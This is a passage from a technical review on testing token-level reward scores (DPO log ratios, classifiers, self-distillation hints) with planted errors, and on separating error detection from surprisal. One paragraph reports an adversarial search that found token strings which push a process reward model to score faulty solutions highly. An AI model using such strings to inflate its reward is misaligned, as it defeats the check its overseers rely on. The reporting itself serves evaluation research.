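The results show that the classifier can apply what it learned to new solutions, which is an achievement because it can't memorise the answer to every multiplication. They don't show how well it would find a kind of error it had never seen. Its hit rate could be much lower on such errors, judging by Zhu and colleagues' bug-repair model, whose success rate halved on bugs made by unfamiliar rules. The hit rates in the table are therefore best read as an upper estimate for unfamiliar errors.

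Another experiment suggests that the classifier does more than recognise corruptions. Fanconi and colleagues trained a smaller interval version, based on Qwen2.5-3B, and added the corruptions one kind at a time. They measured the probability that a correct solution would score higher than an incorrect one, which is 50% for random scores. Without any corruptions, the classifier reached 77%, so it can tell good solutions from bad ones fairly well by learning only from whether final answers match the expert's. With all three kinds of corruption, it reached 85%.

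These figures are for whole solutions, so a classifier could do well on them while marking the wrong token as the error. To separate detecting a wrong solution from locating the error, one could leave operator flips out of the training data and then test whether the classifier finds them. It would also help to test errors that involve neither operators nor altered digits, such as calculating a cost per person when the question asks for the total.

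### Swapping a concept for one that fits

Zhao and colleagues compared the copy with its original, but only at the edit. Fanconi and colleagues looked at the whole text without comparing it with the original. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) compared the two versions at every token, but its edits were not errors.

The researchers were developing a way to write a statement that people with different opinions can accept. For each person, a language model reads a description of that person's views, and the probability it assigns to the next token is used as the person's approval of that token. The search for a good statement works best if a person's views affect mainly the words that bear on them. If a vegetarian's profile also lowered the scores of unrelated words, those irrelevant changes would misdirect the search.

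To check this, Blair and Larson gave Llama 3.1 8B a profile such as "morning" and compared its log probabilities with those it produced when the profile was empty:

ΔL(t) = log π_user(t) − log π_reference(t)

This has the same form as a DPO token score, except that the difference between the two models comes from a prompt instead of preference training. They calculated ΔL for every token in two versions of a text, one with a word that conflicts with the profile and one with a word that suits it. The measure is the size of the difference between the versions:

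change(t) = | ΔL(t) in one version − ΔL(t) in the other |

For example, the "morning" profile might lower the probability of "spaghetti" from 1% to 0.2% and raise that of "pancakes" from 1% to 5%. ΔL would then be −1.6 for "spaghetti" and +1.6 for "pancakes", a change of 3.2. To make tokens comparable, the changes were converted into Z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each change is from the text's average change.

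| Profile | Conflicting and suitable words | Z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | chicken, tofu | 2.69 |
| Lives in a cold climate | beach, mountains | 1.78 |
| Lives in a cold climate | surf, ski | 3.31 |
| Morning | spaghetti, pancakes | 4.26 |
| Favours stricter gun control | less, more (strict) | 2.09 |

The largest changes in each text came at the swapped words. Some texts continue with something unrelated to the profile, which helps check whether the scorer simply reacts to everything after the swap. The one about gun control ends by mentioning a favourite colour, where such a scorer would also have shown large changes. Blair and Larson found the same pattern in further examples and with another model, Gemma 2 9B.

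A Z-score measures how concentrated the changes are, not how large. If all the change in a text of 25 tokens is at a single token, that token's Z-score is 4.9, whether its score moved by 3 or by 0.003. The 4.26 for "spaghetti" is close to the maximum for a text of about that length, so nearly all the change was at that word. When two words in the same text change, as with the beach and the mountains, neither word's Z-score can reach the maximum, which partly explains the 1.78.

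The tokens before the swap also have a change of exactly zero, which lowers the average and makes the swapped word stand out more. Calculating the Z-scores using only the tokens from the swap onwards would be a stricter test.

Blair and Larson also measure only the size of each difference, which shows where the scores changed but not whether the unsuitable word scored lower. The result would be the same if the vegetarian profile favoured chicken. If they kept the sign, the measure would be an ordinary fall in token score, calculated at every position. Their swaps are also not mistakes, since eating spaghetti in the morning is only unusual and a preference for less strict gun laws is an opinion. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a change in a prompt can affect token scores in the relevant place.

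Scores that change in the right place can still be a poor measure of what people want. In a separate test, Blair and Larson used a language model to estimate how well five statements about abortion matched the written opinions of 42 participants, then compared the estimates with the participants' own ratings. The correlation improved when the model was given more of a person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as still "somewhat low" when the model was given the full text.

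### Reward models trained on preferences

None of these three experiments tests scores like RED's, which divide the overall score from a reward model trained on people's preferences among individual tokens. Zhao and colleagues use no reward model, and Blair and Larson rely on prompts. R-AIRL's classifier is the closest, since it also produces a running score. But its dense version is trained on every token, so it has been trained to score unfinished solutions, unlike an ordinary preference-trained reward model. Even a perfect result for R-AIRL would not show that RED's intermediate scores are reliable.

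Testing them would take little compute. One pass of the reward model over each version of a pair gives the running scores needed to calculate the site drop, the off-site change and the share of the total fall. The share matters most here because RED is meant to divide a known total. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Fanconi and colleagues could have used it, because their scores do not add up to the reward for a response.

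The test would need pairs where the total falls. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries with reversed roles would be a good source, since their larger reward model nearly always scored the original higher. The edit site would include every changed word, and the falls at those words would be added together. If they made up a high share of the total fall, the reward model would be penalising the reversal as soon as it appears. If the share were low, most of the penalty would come later, on words that are the same in both versions, and a training algorithm would then penalise those words for a mistake made earlier in the sentence.

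## Separating a reaction to error from a reaction to unusual text

A planted error usually makes a text improbable as well as wrong. After "12 × 15 =", a language model might give "180" a probability of 0.95 and "170" a probability of 0.002. A token's surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, is then about 0.05 for "180" and 6.2 for "170". If a scorer gives "170" the lower score, it may be responding to the wrong product or just to an unusual token in that position.

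This imbalance comes from the way researchers make edited pairs. A model generated the original, so it assigns high probability to most of the tokens, and the editor replaces one of them with a token that the model did not generate. The copy therefore differs from the text that the model would produce, and this distribution shift may account for part of the drop that Zhao and colleagues measured.

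A scorer that penalises improbable tokens rather than errors would discourage unusual but correct methods during training, and it would not penalise mistakes that the model makes habitually.

### The same problem in image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers met this confound earlier. To test methods that rank pixels by how much each one matters to the classifier's answer, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with a flat colour and measured how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that the classifier had not been trained on pictures altered in this way, so accuracy might fall because of the alteration itself, whichever pixels were replaced.

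One experiment tested this with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy on test pictures from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained from scratch on pictures with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original classifier failed largely because the damaged pictures were unfamiliar.

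The ROAR benchmark (short for "remove and retrain") therefore retrains the classifier after removing features, then measures accuracy. One test used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the answer. A deliberately bad ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone. On real images, several popular ranking methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

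A drawback of retraining is that the classifier being tested is no longer the one that the ranking describes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that processing a ranking in ways that add no information about the classifier often improved its ROAR result, and they traced this to a bias towards blurry rankings. Retraining is even less suitable for token scores, because a scorer retrained on edited text would have been trained on planted errors, which is already the weakness of Fanconi and colleagues' test.

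Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagreed with part of this reasoning. They argued that for a given trained model, the altered input clearly caused the change in the prediction. In their view, the problem is that people expect the change to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on input unlike anything in training, the output also depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on single words, then replaces a word with a special mask marker. The classifier has never seen the marker, so it can't have learned its answer from the data.

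In the edited pair, the scorer certainly gave "170" a lower score, but it is unclear whether it learned to do so from examples of bad arithmetic. One way to find out would be to train the scorer several times with different random seeds. If the drop in score varied a lot from seed to seed, chance would explain part of it.

Hase and colleagues proposed a remedy for text classifiers. During training, they added a second copy of each example with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers but by only 31.6 points in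 those trained on incomplete text. More than two fifths of the words' apparent importance therefore seems to have come from the unfamiliarity of text with gaps.

### When surprisal cancels in a log ratio

DPO's token score compares log probabilities from two models, so for a single-token edit one can write the site drop in terms of surprisal. Let the extra surprisal be the surprisal of the wrong token minus that of the right one. Then

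site drop = β × (extra surprisal under the trained model − extra surprisal under the reference model)

The drop is zero if the edit adds the same surprisal under both models. Log ratios are useful here because a word that is merely rare should be about equally improbable under both. But preference training can change the probabilities a model gives rare words in general.

Suppose training only made the model more confident in its usual wording, by raising every next-token probability to the power of 1.2 and rescaling the results to add up to one. The right and wrong tokens follow the same text, so the rescaling affects both equally, and the extra surprisal becomes 1.2 times what it was. If the extra surprisal was 5 under the reference model and β is 0.1, the site drop is 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 0.1. This training taught the model nothing about errors, and replacing "keeps" with "retains" would give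 the same drop if "retains" were as improbable as the wrong token.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that log-ratio rewards depend heavily on the choice of words. They trained two reward models from each of six language models, one with an added output layer and one that uses log ratios, on the same preference data. They then tested both on responses that had been paraphrased or translated. The log-ratio models did worse than the others on these responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that this is because training that raises the log-ratio reward of one response may not raise, and may even lower, the reward of another response with the same meaning in different words. These results are for whole responses, so the size of the effect at a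 single edited token remains unknown.

### Log ratios that come from a hint

In some newer methods, both probabilities come from the same model. It reads the response once with a hint, such as a reference solution or comments on its attempt, and once without:

s(t) = log π(yₜ | x, hint, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Self-distillation trains the model without the hint to behave more as it does with the hint. A token scores below zero if the hint makes it less likely. The hint should make mistakes less likely, but it may do the same to any phrasing it doesn't use.

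If the model wrote the response itself, the expected score is negative even when it contains no errors. Suppose the model is equally likely to start a sentence with "So" or "Therefore", and a hint written in formal language changes this to 20% and 80%. "So" scores log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.92 and "Therefore" scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = +0.47. The model writes each half the time, so the average is −0.22. In general, the average is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative.

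Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, measured such scores for gpt-oss-20b, a language model with about 20 billion parameters. The average was −0.033 for correct solutions and −0.050 for incorrect ones. Incorrect solutions scored lower, as they should, but only slightly. Both averages are negative, as the calculation above predicts, so a negative score alone does not indicate a mistake.

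For training, the researchers used a version that compares a helpful hint with a plausible but wrong one, and subtracts the average score that the model's possible next tokens would get. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the average token score ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. A separate language model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to tell the solutions apart. The token score's accuracy was 58.8% when the hint came from a judge that had read the same solution. With hints from other solutions to the same problem, it was 51.2% or 41.6%, depending on the type of hint. Some of the 58.8% may therefore reflect a match in wording between a solution and comments about it.

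Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a score that fails on whole solutions must also fail on tokens. This holds for exact advantages, which add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, so their sum is higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one to the same question. The conclusion is less certain for the scores in the experiment, because the researchers capped them and averaged them over solutions of different lengths.

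In a separate analysis, large scores were concentrated at positions with high entropy, where the model gives a fair chance to many different next tokens. Entropy is the surprisal expected before the next token is seen. The tenth of tokens with the highest entropy held 57% to 71% of the advantage mass, which is the sum of the absolute values of all token advantages. On average, the absolute advantage of a token in that group was 12 to 22 times that of a token outside it.

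High entropy can mark a real decision, such as which method to try, so this concentration could be useful. But high entropy can also mark a free choice of words. Nguyen and colleagues consider the score least informative about reasoning at these positions. They cite another group's finding that much of the signal from a hint falls on punctuation and words like "the". They also cite a finding that self-distillation kept much of its benefit with a worked solution to a different problem, even a deliberately corrupted one.

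Adding the token scores lowered accuracy on AIME. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct reached 64.2%, while five ways of adding the scores gave between 24.2% and 33.9%. A hint worked much better in biology. With the correct answer as its hint, Qwen3-8B went from 31.5% to 58.3% on held-out questions in one setting and from 26.3% to 54.3% in the other. Its scores ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 92% of the time in the first setting and 81% in the second. But a hint that gives the answer will raise the scores of the tokens that state it, so those rankings may be weak evidence about the reasoning before them.

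Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, reported token scores that show the influence of wording more directly. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved mathematics problems, and the researchers compared two kinds of hint. One was a reference solution, and the other was a critique in which a larger model copied the correct steps word for word and replaced the first wrong step with a right one.

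With the reference solution, almost every token in one fully correct solution scored negative, because the two solutions reached the same answer with different phrasing and notation. With the critique, scores were positive throughout. In a solution with an error, scores with the reference solution were again low nearly everywhere, while scores with the critique fell sharply at the tokens after the mistake. Penalties for style that are spread across many tokens can make the penalty for an error hard to detect.

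A method that detects errors should produce a sharp fall like this one, but two variations make the result harder to interpret. When the critique confirmed that the steps were correct without repeating them, correct tokens scored negative again. When it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, even the wrong tokens scored mostly positive. The critique judged the solution correctly in both cases, but the scores depended on which words it had copied. Kara and Ersoy suspect that this happens because the model tends to continue a phrase the way it continued earlier in the context.

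A neutral edit, in which the critique replaces a correct step with a differently worded correct step, would test whether the scores fall as sharply as they do at an error. Kara and Ersoy did not try this, and their evidence consists of plots for individual solutions. The critique also gave the best accuracy after training, at 35.8% compared with 30.6% for the reference solution. But the test had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick the best checkpoint for each method, so a gap of five points could easily be chance.

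### Reward models and trained classifiers

RED's reward model was trained only on finished responses, so any score partway through a response is for unfamiliar input, with or without a planted error. Both versions of an edited pair are scored at the same point, so the effect would cancel if being unfinished lowered both scores equally, but that isn't guaranteed. In a finished response, later words can make sense of an unusual one, but the score at the edit is computed before any of them appear.

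Odd text can also raise a score. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that would make a process reward model give high scores to faulty solutions. For Skywork's model with 1.5 billion parameters, a string of 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and from 0.31 to 0.92 on new problems. The strings were mostly connecting words such as "Therefore" and formatting marks. Skywork's model with 7 billion parameters was much more resistant, and Qwen's gave lower scores with the string than without it. A search finds extreme cases that an editor would not write by accident, but these results mean that the oddness of a planted error could raise its score and hide a real reaction to the mistake.

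A classifier trained on edited text can learn to recognise signs of the editing. In Fanconi and colleagues' training data, a program had altered numbers in the bad examples, so the classifier could learn that a number that doesn't fit the surrounding text is bad, without checking any arithmetic. TLCR's data would have the opposite effect, because its good examples were GPT-4's own words. If GPT-4 also planted the test errors, its style might raise the score of a wrong word.

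To guard against this danger, Shihab and colleagues checked by hand that their altered solutions kept the original style. A reader can catch obvious traces of editing, but a classifier can use small differences in token probabilities that no reader would notice. A stricter check would be to train a separate classifier to tell neutral edits from untouched text. Every text in that comparison is correct, so if the classifier succeeds, the edits leave traces. A remedy like Hase and colleagues' would be to include neutral edits and repairs among the scorer's good training examples, so that signs of editing no longer predict a bad label.

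### Rewriting there and back

An edit that rewords a whole sentence also changes things unrelated to the error. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) developed a correction for such side effects in order to measure how much a reward model responds to one attribute of a response, such as sentiment or length. GPT-4o rewrote responses to change only that attribute, but it also tended to correct typing errors and make other small improvements. Comparing the original with the rewrite would count those improvements as part of the attribute's effect.

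RATE has the model rewrite the response a second time, to restore the attribute, and compares the two rewritten versions. For a planted error, let E(y) be a rewrite of the correct response y that introduces the error, and C(E(y)) a rewrite of that copy that corrects it. The estimate is the average over many responses of

R(x, C(E(y))) − R(x, E(y))

where R is the reward model's score and x is the prompt. If both rewrites have tidier punctuation than the original, the effect of the punctuation cancels. For responses that start out wrong, one corrects the error first, reintroduces it, and again subtracts the score of the wrong version from that of the correct one. RATE's overall estimate averages the two results, weighted by the number of responses of each kind.

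Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two assumptions:

- The side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typing errors when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
- The side effects add a separate amount to the reward, and that amount is the same whether or not the response has the attribute.

The first assumption is doubtful for planted errors, because a model correcting a mistake may add a sentence of explanation, while a model planting a mistake probably won't. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalized clumsy wording more in a wrong answer than in a right one.

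To test RATE, the researchers chose an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typing errors to the reviews that started with one. In one example, a review full of misspellings scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, shows no effect. Over many reviews, as the researchers added more typing errors, RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite fell further below zero.

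A second test measured whether the length of a review affects a sentiment classifier, which it shouldn't. RATE again estimated an effect near zero, even when most of the long reviews in the data were positive. A single rewrite also came close to zero, but its estimate drifted as the correlation between length and sentiment grew stronger. On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. The researchers suggest that much of the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may come from how people have measured it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice each costs about $60.

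RATE adds little when the edit is a single token, because there are no side effects to cancel. If a program changes "180" to "170" and then changes it back, C(E(y)) is identical to y, so the formula becomes the ordinary comparison, the original's score minus the edited copy's.

Rewriting the sentence also doesn't solve the surprisal problem. The wrong number is still less probable than the right one, so the two rewrites differ in surprisal just as the original and the copy with the planted error do.

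### Comparing an error with something equally odd

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs edits for which they predict different results.

| Replacement | Correct? | Surprisal compared with the original | If the score follows correctness | If the score follows surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planted error | No | Much higher | Falls | Falls |
| Neutral edit | Yes | Much higher | Stays level | Falls |
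| Error that the model often makes | No | Slightly higher | Falls | Hardly falls |
| Error that is likelier than the right answer | No | Lower | Falls | Rises |

In the summary of the club's notice, the planted error changed "48 members" to "35 members". A neutral edit could change it to "four dozen members", which is true but unusual. Suppose "48" has a token score of 0.4, "35" has −0.7, and the two words "four dozen" average −0.4. The error lowers the score by 1.1 and the neutral edit lowers it by 0.8:

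adjusted drop = drop for the error − drop for the neutral edit = 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3

On these figures, nearly three quarters of the drop would have occurred without any mistake. Both drops start from the score of "48", so it cancels out, and the adjusted drop is the score of the odd but correct wording minus the score of the wrong one.

An adjusted drop is also less certain than a raw one. With 200 such sites and a standard deviation of 1.5 between them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. Detecting a drop that remains after adjustment may take hundreds of pairs, even when a few dozen are enough to detect the raw drop.

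A neutral edit has to be as unusual as the planted error, and ordinary paraphrases often aren't. Tiwari and colleagues' harmless rewordings barely changed the scores, but GPT-4o wrote them, and its phrasing is probably fluent and predictable, so the result doesn't show how the two process reward models score a correct token with a surprisal of 6. Shihab and colleagues planned controls with stranger text, made by inserting neutral filler or shuffling the steps at random.

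The way a researcher combines step scores can also affect the control. Shihab and colleagues found that adding redundant steps, which restate or check earlier ones, raised the score from Qwen's process reward model by more than a tenth in 47.6% of solutions. In Tiwari and colleagues' test, extra words hardly changed the same model's score. Part of the difference may be arithmetic. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score, which an extra step can't raise unless it changes the scores of other steps, whereas an average rises whenever the added steps score above it.

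A researcher can check that a neutral edit is about as unusual as an error by measuring the surprisal of both, and keep only the pairs that match. If close matches are scarce, the researcher can use the neutral edits to estimate how much surprisal alone lowers the score. Suppose the scores of neutral edits fall by 0.15 for each unit of extra surprisal. An error with 6 extra units should then lose 0.9 from surprisal alone. If it loses 1.1, the remaining 0.2 is the estimated effect of the mistake. This correction is reliable only if some of the neutral edits are as improbable as the errors.

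A DPO score is computed only from a token's surprisal under two models, the trained model and the reference model. If an error and a neutral edit are matched on both surprisals, they have the same score by definition, and the adjusted drop is zero however good the scorer is. They can instead be matched on surprisal under the reference model alone, or under an unrelated model.

The position of the neutral edit also matters. A number in a calculation usually has low entropy because the preceding text determines it, while a verb in a sentence may have many good alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues' token advantages were spread unevenly, so a neutral edit to a verb is a poor control for an error in a number. "Four dozen" avoids this problem because it replaces the same token as the error.

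Another approach is to sample the errors from the model. The researcher cuts the response just before the site, samples the next token many times and keeps the wrong ones. If the model writes "170" in 3% of samples, that token's surprisal is about 3.5 nats, compared with 16 for a number the model would write once in ten million. The best sites are those where the model gives a right and a wrong token similar probabilities. If the right number has a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4, their surprisals are 0.7 and 0.9, which leaves little difference in surprisal to correct for.

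The surprisal should come from the scorer's own language model where possible, since text that is likely under one model may be unlikely under another. Hase and colleagues filled gaps with plausible words from a language model. Their classifiers' accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best alternative, which was either hiding the words or replacing them with the mask token. Some of that loss probably came from plausible words that changed the meaning, so it doesn't measure only how unusual the text was to the classifiers.

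### Improbable because it is wrong

A serious objection to these controls is that a comparison at equal surprisal removes some of the effect that the test is meant to find. A good language model gives "170" a low probability because it has learned that 12 × 15 is 180, so the token's surprisal partly measures the error.

Matching also changes which errors are in the test. Low-surprisal errors are those the model fails to detect, and a scorer built on the same model will probably miss many of them too. A neutral edit with a surprisal of 8 has to be quite strange, and readers may have good reason to dislike it. For example, a reward model that scores "48 members" above "four dozen members" may be reflecting its annotators' taste. In both cases the adjusted drop is too small. It can also be too large, if the neutral edit was less odd than the error. The club's summary should therefore report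 both the raw drop of 1.1 and the adjusted drop of 0.3.

When the facts come from the prompt, a researcher can measure oddness separately from error by computing the surprisal of each version with the notice removed. Without the notice, nothing in the prompt favors "48 members" over "35 members", so the two should have similar surprisal, while "four dozen members" is still unusual. Suppose "35" has 8 units more surprisal than "48" with the notice and 0.1 more without it. Almost all of the extra surprisal then comes from contradicting the notice, which a scorer should detect, and there is hardly any oddness to subtract.

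The scorer could still be doing something simpler, such as checking whether the number appears in the notice. Scoring a correct number that the notice doesn't state would test for this. For example, if the notice lists 30 adults and 18 children but not the total, "48" is correct but doesn't appear in the notice.

Arithmetic is harder, because "12 × 15 =" stands directly before the answer and removing it would leave no calculation. One could measure surprisal with a small model that has learned what solutions look like but can't multiply. Such a model would assign similar surprisal to "170" and "180", since both are ordinary three-digit numbers.

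Planting errors that a language model rates as more probable than the correct text avoids most of these difficulties. For example, a small model may give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". If the score falls when an editor changes "Canberra" to "Sydney", surprisal can't explain the drop, because the edit lowered it. If the score doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the scorer may have the same factual error as the model.

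## Whether planted errors stand in for errors models make

Suppose a model gets the cinema problem wrong by itself. It might write:

"Each ticket brings in £15 but the film costs £40, so each ticket loses £25. 12 × 25 = 300. The cinema loses £300."

The arithmetic is right throughout, but the solution charges the hire fee to every ticket instead of once. Its opening words make "£25" the obvious next number. A planted "12 × 15 = 170" is different because it puts a wrong number into a solution that was correct up to that point. A token score could drop reliably at errors like the 170 and barely change at the £25.

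### What planting gains and what it gives up

A natural error is one a model makes by itself while generating a response. Natural errors are awkward to test with because someone has to find them, a capable model makes few of them on easy problems, and there is no copy of the response without the error. A researcher who plants errors knows where they are, can make as many as the test needs, and has an otherwise identical correct version of each response.

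In *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014) defended the use of artificial errors to study typing slips that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from". Collections of natural slips with their corrections are hard to find, whereas a program can put artificial ones into any kind of text. Wilcox-O'Hearn also listed the usual complaints that artificial errors may be unrealistically easy to detect and that some types may be missing or too common. To the first, Wilcox-O'Hearn replied that an error is easy only for current models, so researchers can keep adjusting the program to produce errors those models miss.

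Using planted errors to stand in for natural ones raises a problem with language models that hardly arises with typing slips. A planted error follows sound text, whereas the text before a natural error may already be going wrong. By the time the model writes "£25", it has already compared the price of one ticket with the cost of the whole film. A scorer trained to detect where a good argument breaks would find no such break at "£25".

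Wilcox-O'Hearn's experiment also shows a weakness in comparing pairs of sentences. Each word in a set of Wikipedia articles had a 1 in 200 chance of being replaced by a similarly spelled one. A simple model that predicts each word from the two before it could nearly always tell an original sentence from a copy with one random change. But when any word in the sentence might be the error, the same kind of model could not reliably find the errors without introducing many new ones.

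Measuring a site drop is closer to the easy task, because the researcher already knows where to look, while training is closer to the hard one. If a scorer penalises 95% of wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones, then in a 200-token response with one wrong token, it penalises about ten correct tokens for each wrong one. Measuring only the site would miss these wrongly penalised tokens even if the errors were natural.

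### Seeded errors in spreadsheets and programs

Software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s, a practice called error seeding. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces the idea to a 1972 method for estimating how many errors a program still contains. One person seeds the program with errors and a tester looks for them. If the tester finds 8 of 10 seeded errors and also 20 that nobody seeded, the program presumably had about 25 errors of its own, and five are left.

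The calculation assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as unseeded ones. According to the research that Aurigemma and Panko review, the method gave good estimates for easy-to-find errors but poor ones for hard-to-find errors. People tend to seed faults that are simple to define, and they struggle to deliberately recreate the errors that programmers make without noticing.

The same doubt applied to software that looks for mistakes in spreadsheets. In one earlier study, the researcher planted 17 errors in a company's spreadsheet and tried several checking programs on it. The two best caught 80% and 84% of the errors, about as many as a good human inspector. In another study, with 15 planted errors and 11 tools, the tools caught an average of only 27%, and detection rates for individual errors ranged from 0% to 82%.

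Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors instead. They took 44 spreadsheets, containing 97 errors, in which business students had projected a company's income from a written description. Other students inspected one spreadsheet each and found 56% of the errors, which is within the 50% to 80% range from studies with seeded errors. Five more students ran two checking programs, Excel's own error check and Spreadsheet Professional, and judged whether each program had usefully flagged each known error. They recorded five useful flags in 970 judgments.

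About 84% of the errors were planning errors, in which the student had the wrong formula in mind before typing. These are hard to see on the sheet because the formula would be correct for a different calculation. The £25 in the cinema solution is a planning error. People found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the slips in carrying out a correct plan.

There may be other explanations for why the programs did so badly. The study tested only their flagging functions, not the maps of a spreadsheet's structure that some of them can draw. The spreadsheets were also small student exercises. In a study of 50 working business spreadsheets from 2008, software found about four fifths of the errors identified. That figure leaves out errors that nobody found, though, and the inspectors averaged only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, which Aurigemma and Panko think was too short to catch many planning errors.

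The most useful finding here for testing token scores is that human inspectors did about equally well on seeded errors and the students' natural ones, while the programs were useful on some seeded errors and nearly useless on the natural ones. Whether a planted error is a fair substitute for a natural one may therefore depend on the detector.

Mutation testing is a modern form of seeding. A program makes many small changes to working code, such as turning a plus into a minus, and developers check whether their tests catch these "mutants". *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after controlling for how much of the code each suite ran. About 73% of the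 real faults had mutants that behaved similarly enough for the same tests to catch both.

Finding the faulty line in a program is harder than detecting that the program is faulty, and it is a closer parallel to scoring tokens. Fault-localisation methods rank lines of code by how suspicious they look. In *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) re-examined ten published claims that one such method is better than another. On 2,995 artificial faults, seven of the ten comparisons agreed with the published results, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. On 310 real faults from the same six programs, none of the ten claims held up, and each difference was either negligible or favoured the other method.

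The two results are compatible because mutants can show roughly how good a set of tests is without showing which method best locates the fault. A researcher who plants errors to choose between RED, DPO and a trained classifier is, like Pearson and colleagues, comparing methods for locating errors.

### Detectors tested on both kinds of error

Researchers who plant errors to test token scores have not usually run the same scorer on natural errors. Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, made this comparison for detectors that judge a chatbot's answers. The chatbot received arguments for and against a controversial proposal, and had to present all of them and add none. The researchers counted an added argument as a hallucination and a dropped one as a coverage error.

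They found natural errors by reading the chatbot's responses, and made artificial ones by editing the list of arguments instead of the response. Removing an argument from the list turns the passage that presents it into a hallucination, and adding one makes the response incomplete. Because the response stays as the chatbot wrote it, no clumsy edit can reveal the error. Removing arguments could be adapted for token scores, because the same words are right with one prompt and wrong with the other.

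The researchers tested three detectors. Word overlap checks which words the response and the arguments share. Salience uses the chatbot's gradients to estimate how strongly each word of the arguments influenced each word of the response. The third is a classifier, a large language model tuned on 503 examples whose errors were all artificial. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a response with an error as more suspect than one without, so guessing would score 50%.

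| Errors in the test | Hallucination: overlap | Salience | Classifier | Coverage: overlap | Salience | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, clear-cut | 84.0% | 80.8% | 95.3% | 79.5% | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Artificial | 77.2% | 73.6% | 99.8% | 89.0% | 87.5% | 98.6% |
| Artificial, paraphrased arguments | 68.0% | 70.8% | 97.7% | 74.6% | 83.1% | 99.3% |
| Natural, ambiguous | 81.4% | 77.2% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 75.5% | 75.6% |

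The classifier scores better on artificial errors than on natural ones. For hallucinations, it misorders about one pair in 500 on the plain artificial set and about one in 21 on the clear-cut natural set. Word overlap and salience, however, score better on natural hallucinations than on artificial ones. One possible reason is that an artificial hallucination is a real argument about the topic and may share words with the arguments that remain on the list. Planted errors are therefore not always easier to detect than natural ones, so a researcher can't correct for the difference by lowering every score by a few points.

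The classifier comes first in all three rows for clear-cut errors, so testing on artificial errors identifies the best detector for them. It is less reliable for identifying the second-best detector. For coverage errors, salience beats word overlap on natural errors but narrowly loses to it on plain artificial ones.

On ambiguous natural errors, even the top-ranked detector changes. These errors include partial changes of meaning, such as "consensus" turning into "unanimity", as well as repeated arguments and arguments credited to the wrong side. On the ambiguous coverage errors, word overlap scores 83.4% and the classifier 75.6%. Annotators agreed less about these cases, so some of the labels may be wrong. But planted errors have to be certainly wrong for the answer key to be trustworthy, so planted-error tests normally exclude such cases, and with them some of the errors that detectors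 find hardest.

Chang and colleagues also tested how well word overlap and salience identify the individual words in a hallucination, which is closer to token scoring. On clear-cut natural errors, salience scored 72.4% and word overlap 67.3%. On the two artificial sets, salience scored 71.0% and 67.3%, and word overlap 69.7% and 61.4%. Scores were similar for clear-cut natural errors and artificial ones, and salience scored higher on all three sets. On ambiguous natural errors, both methods scored 54.2%, barely better than guessing.

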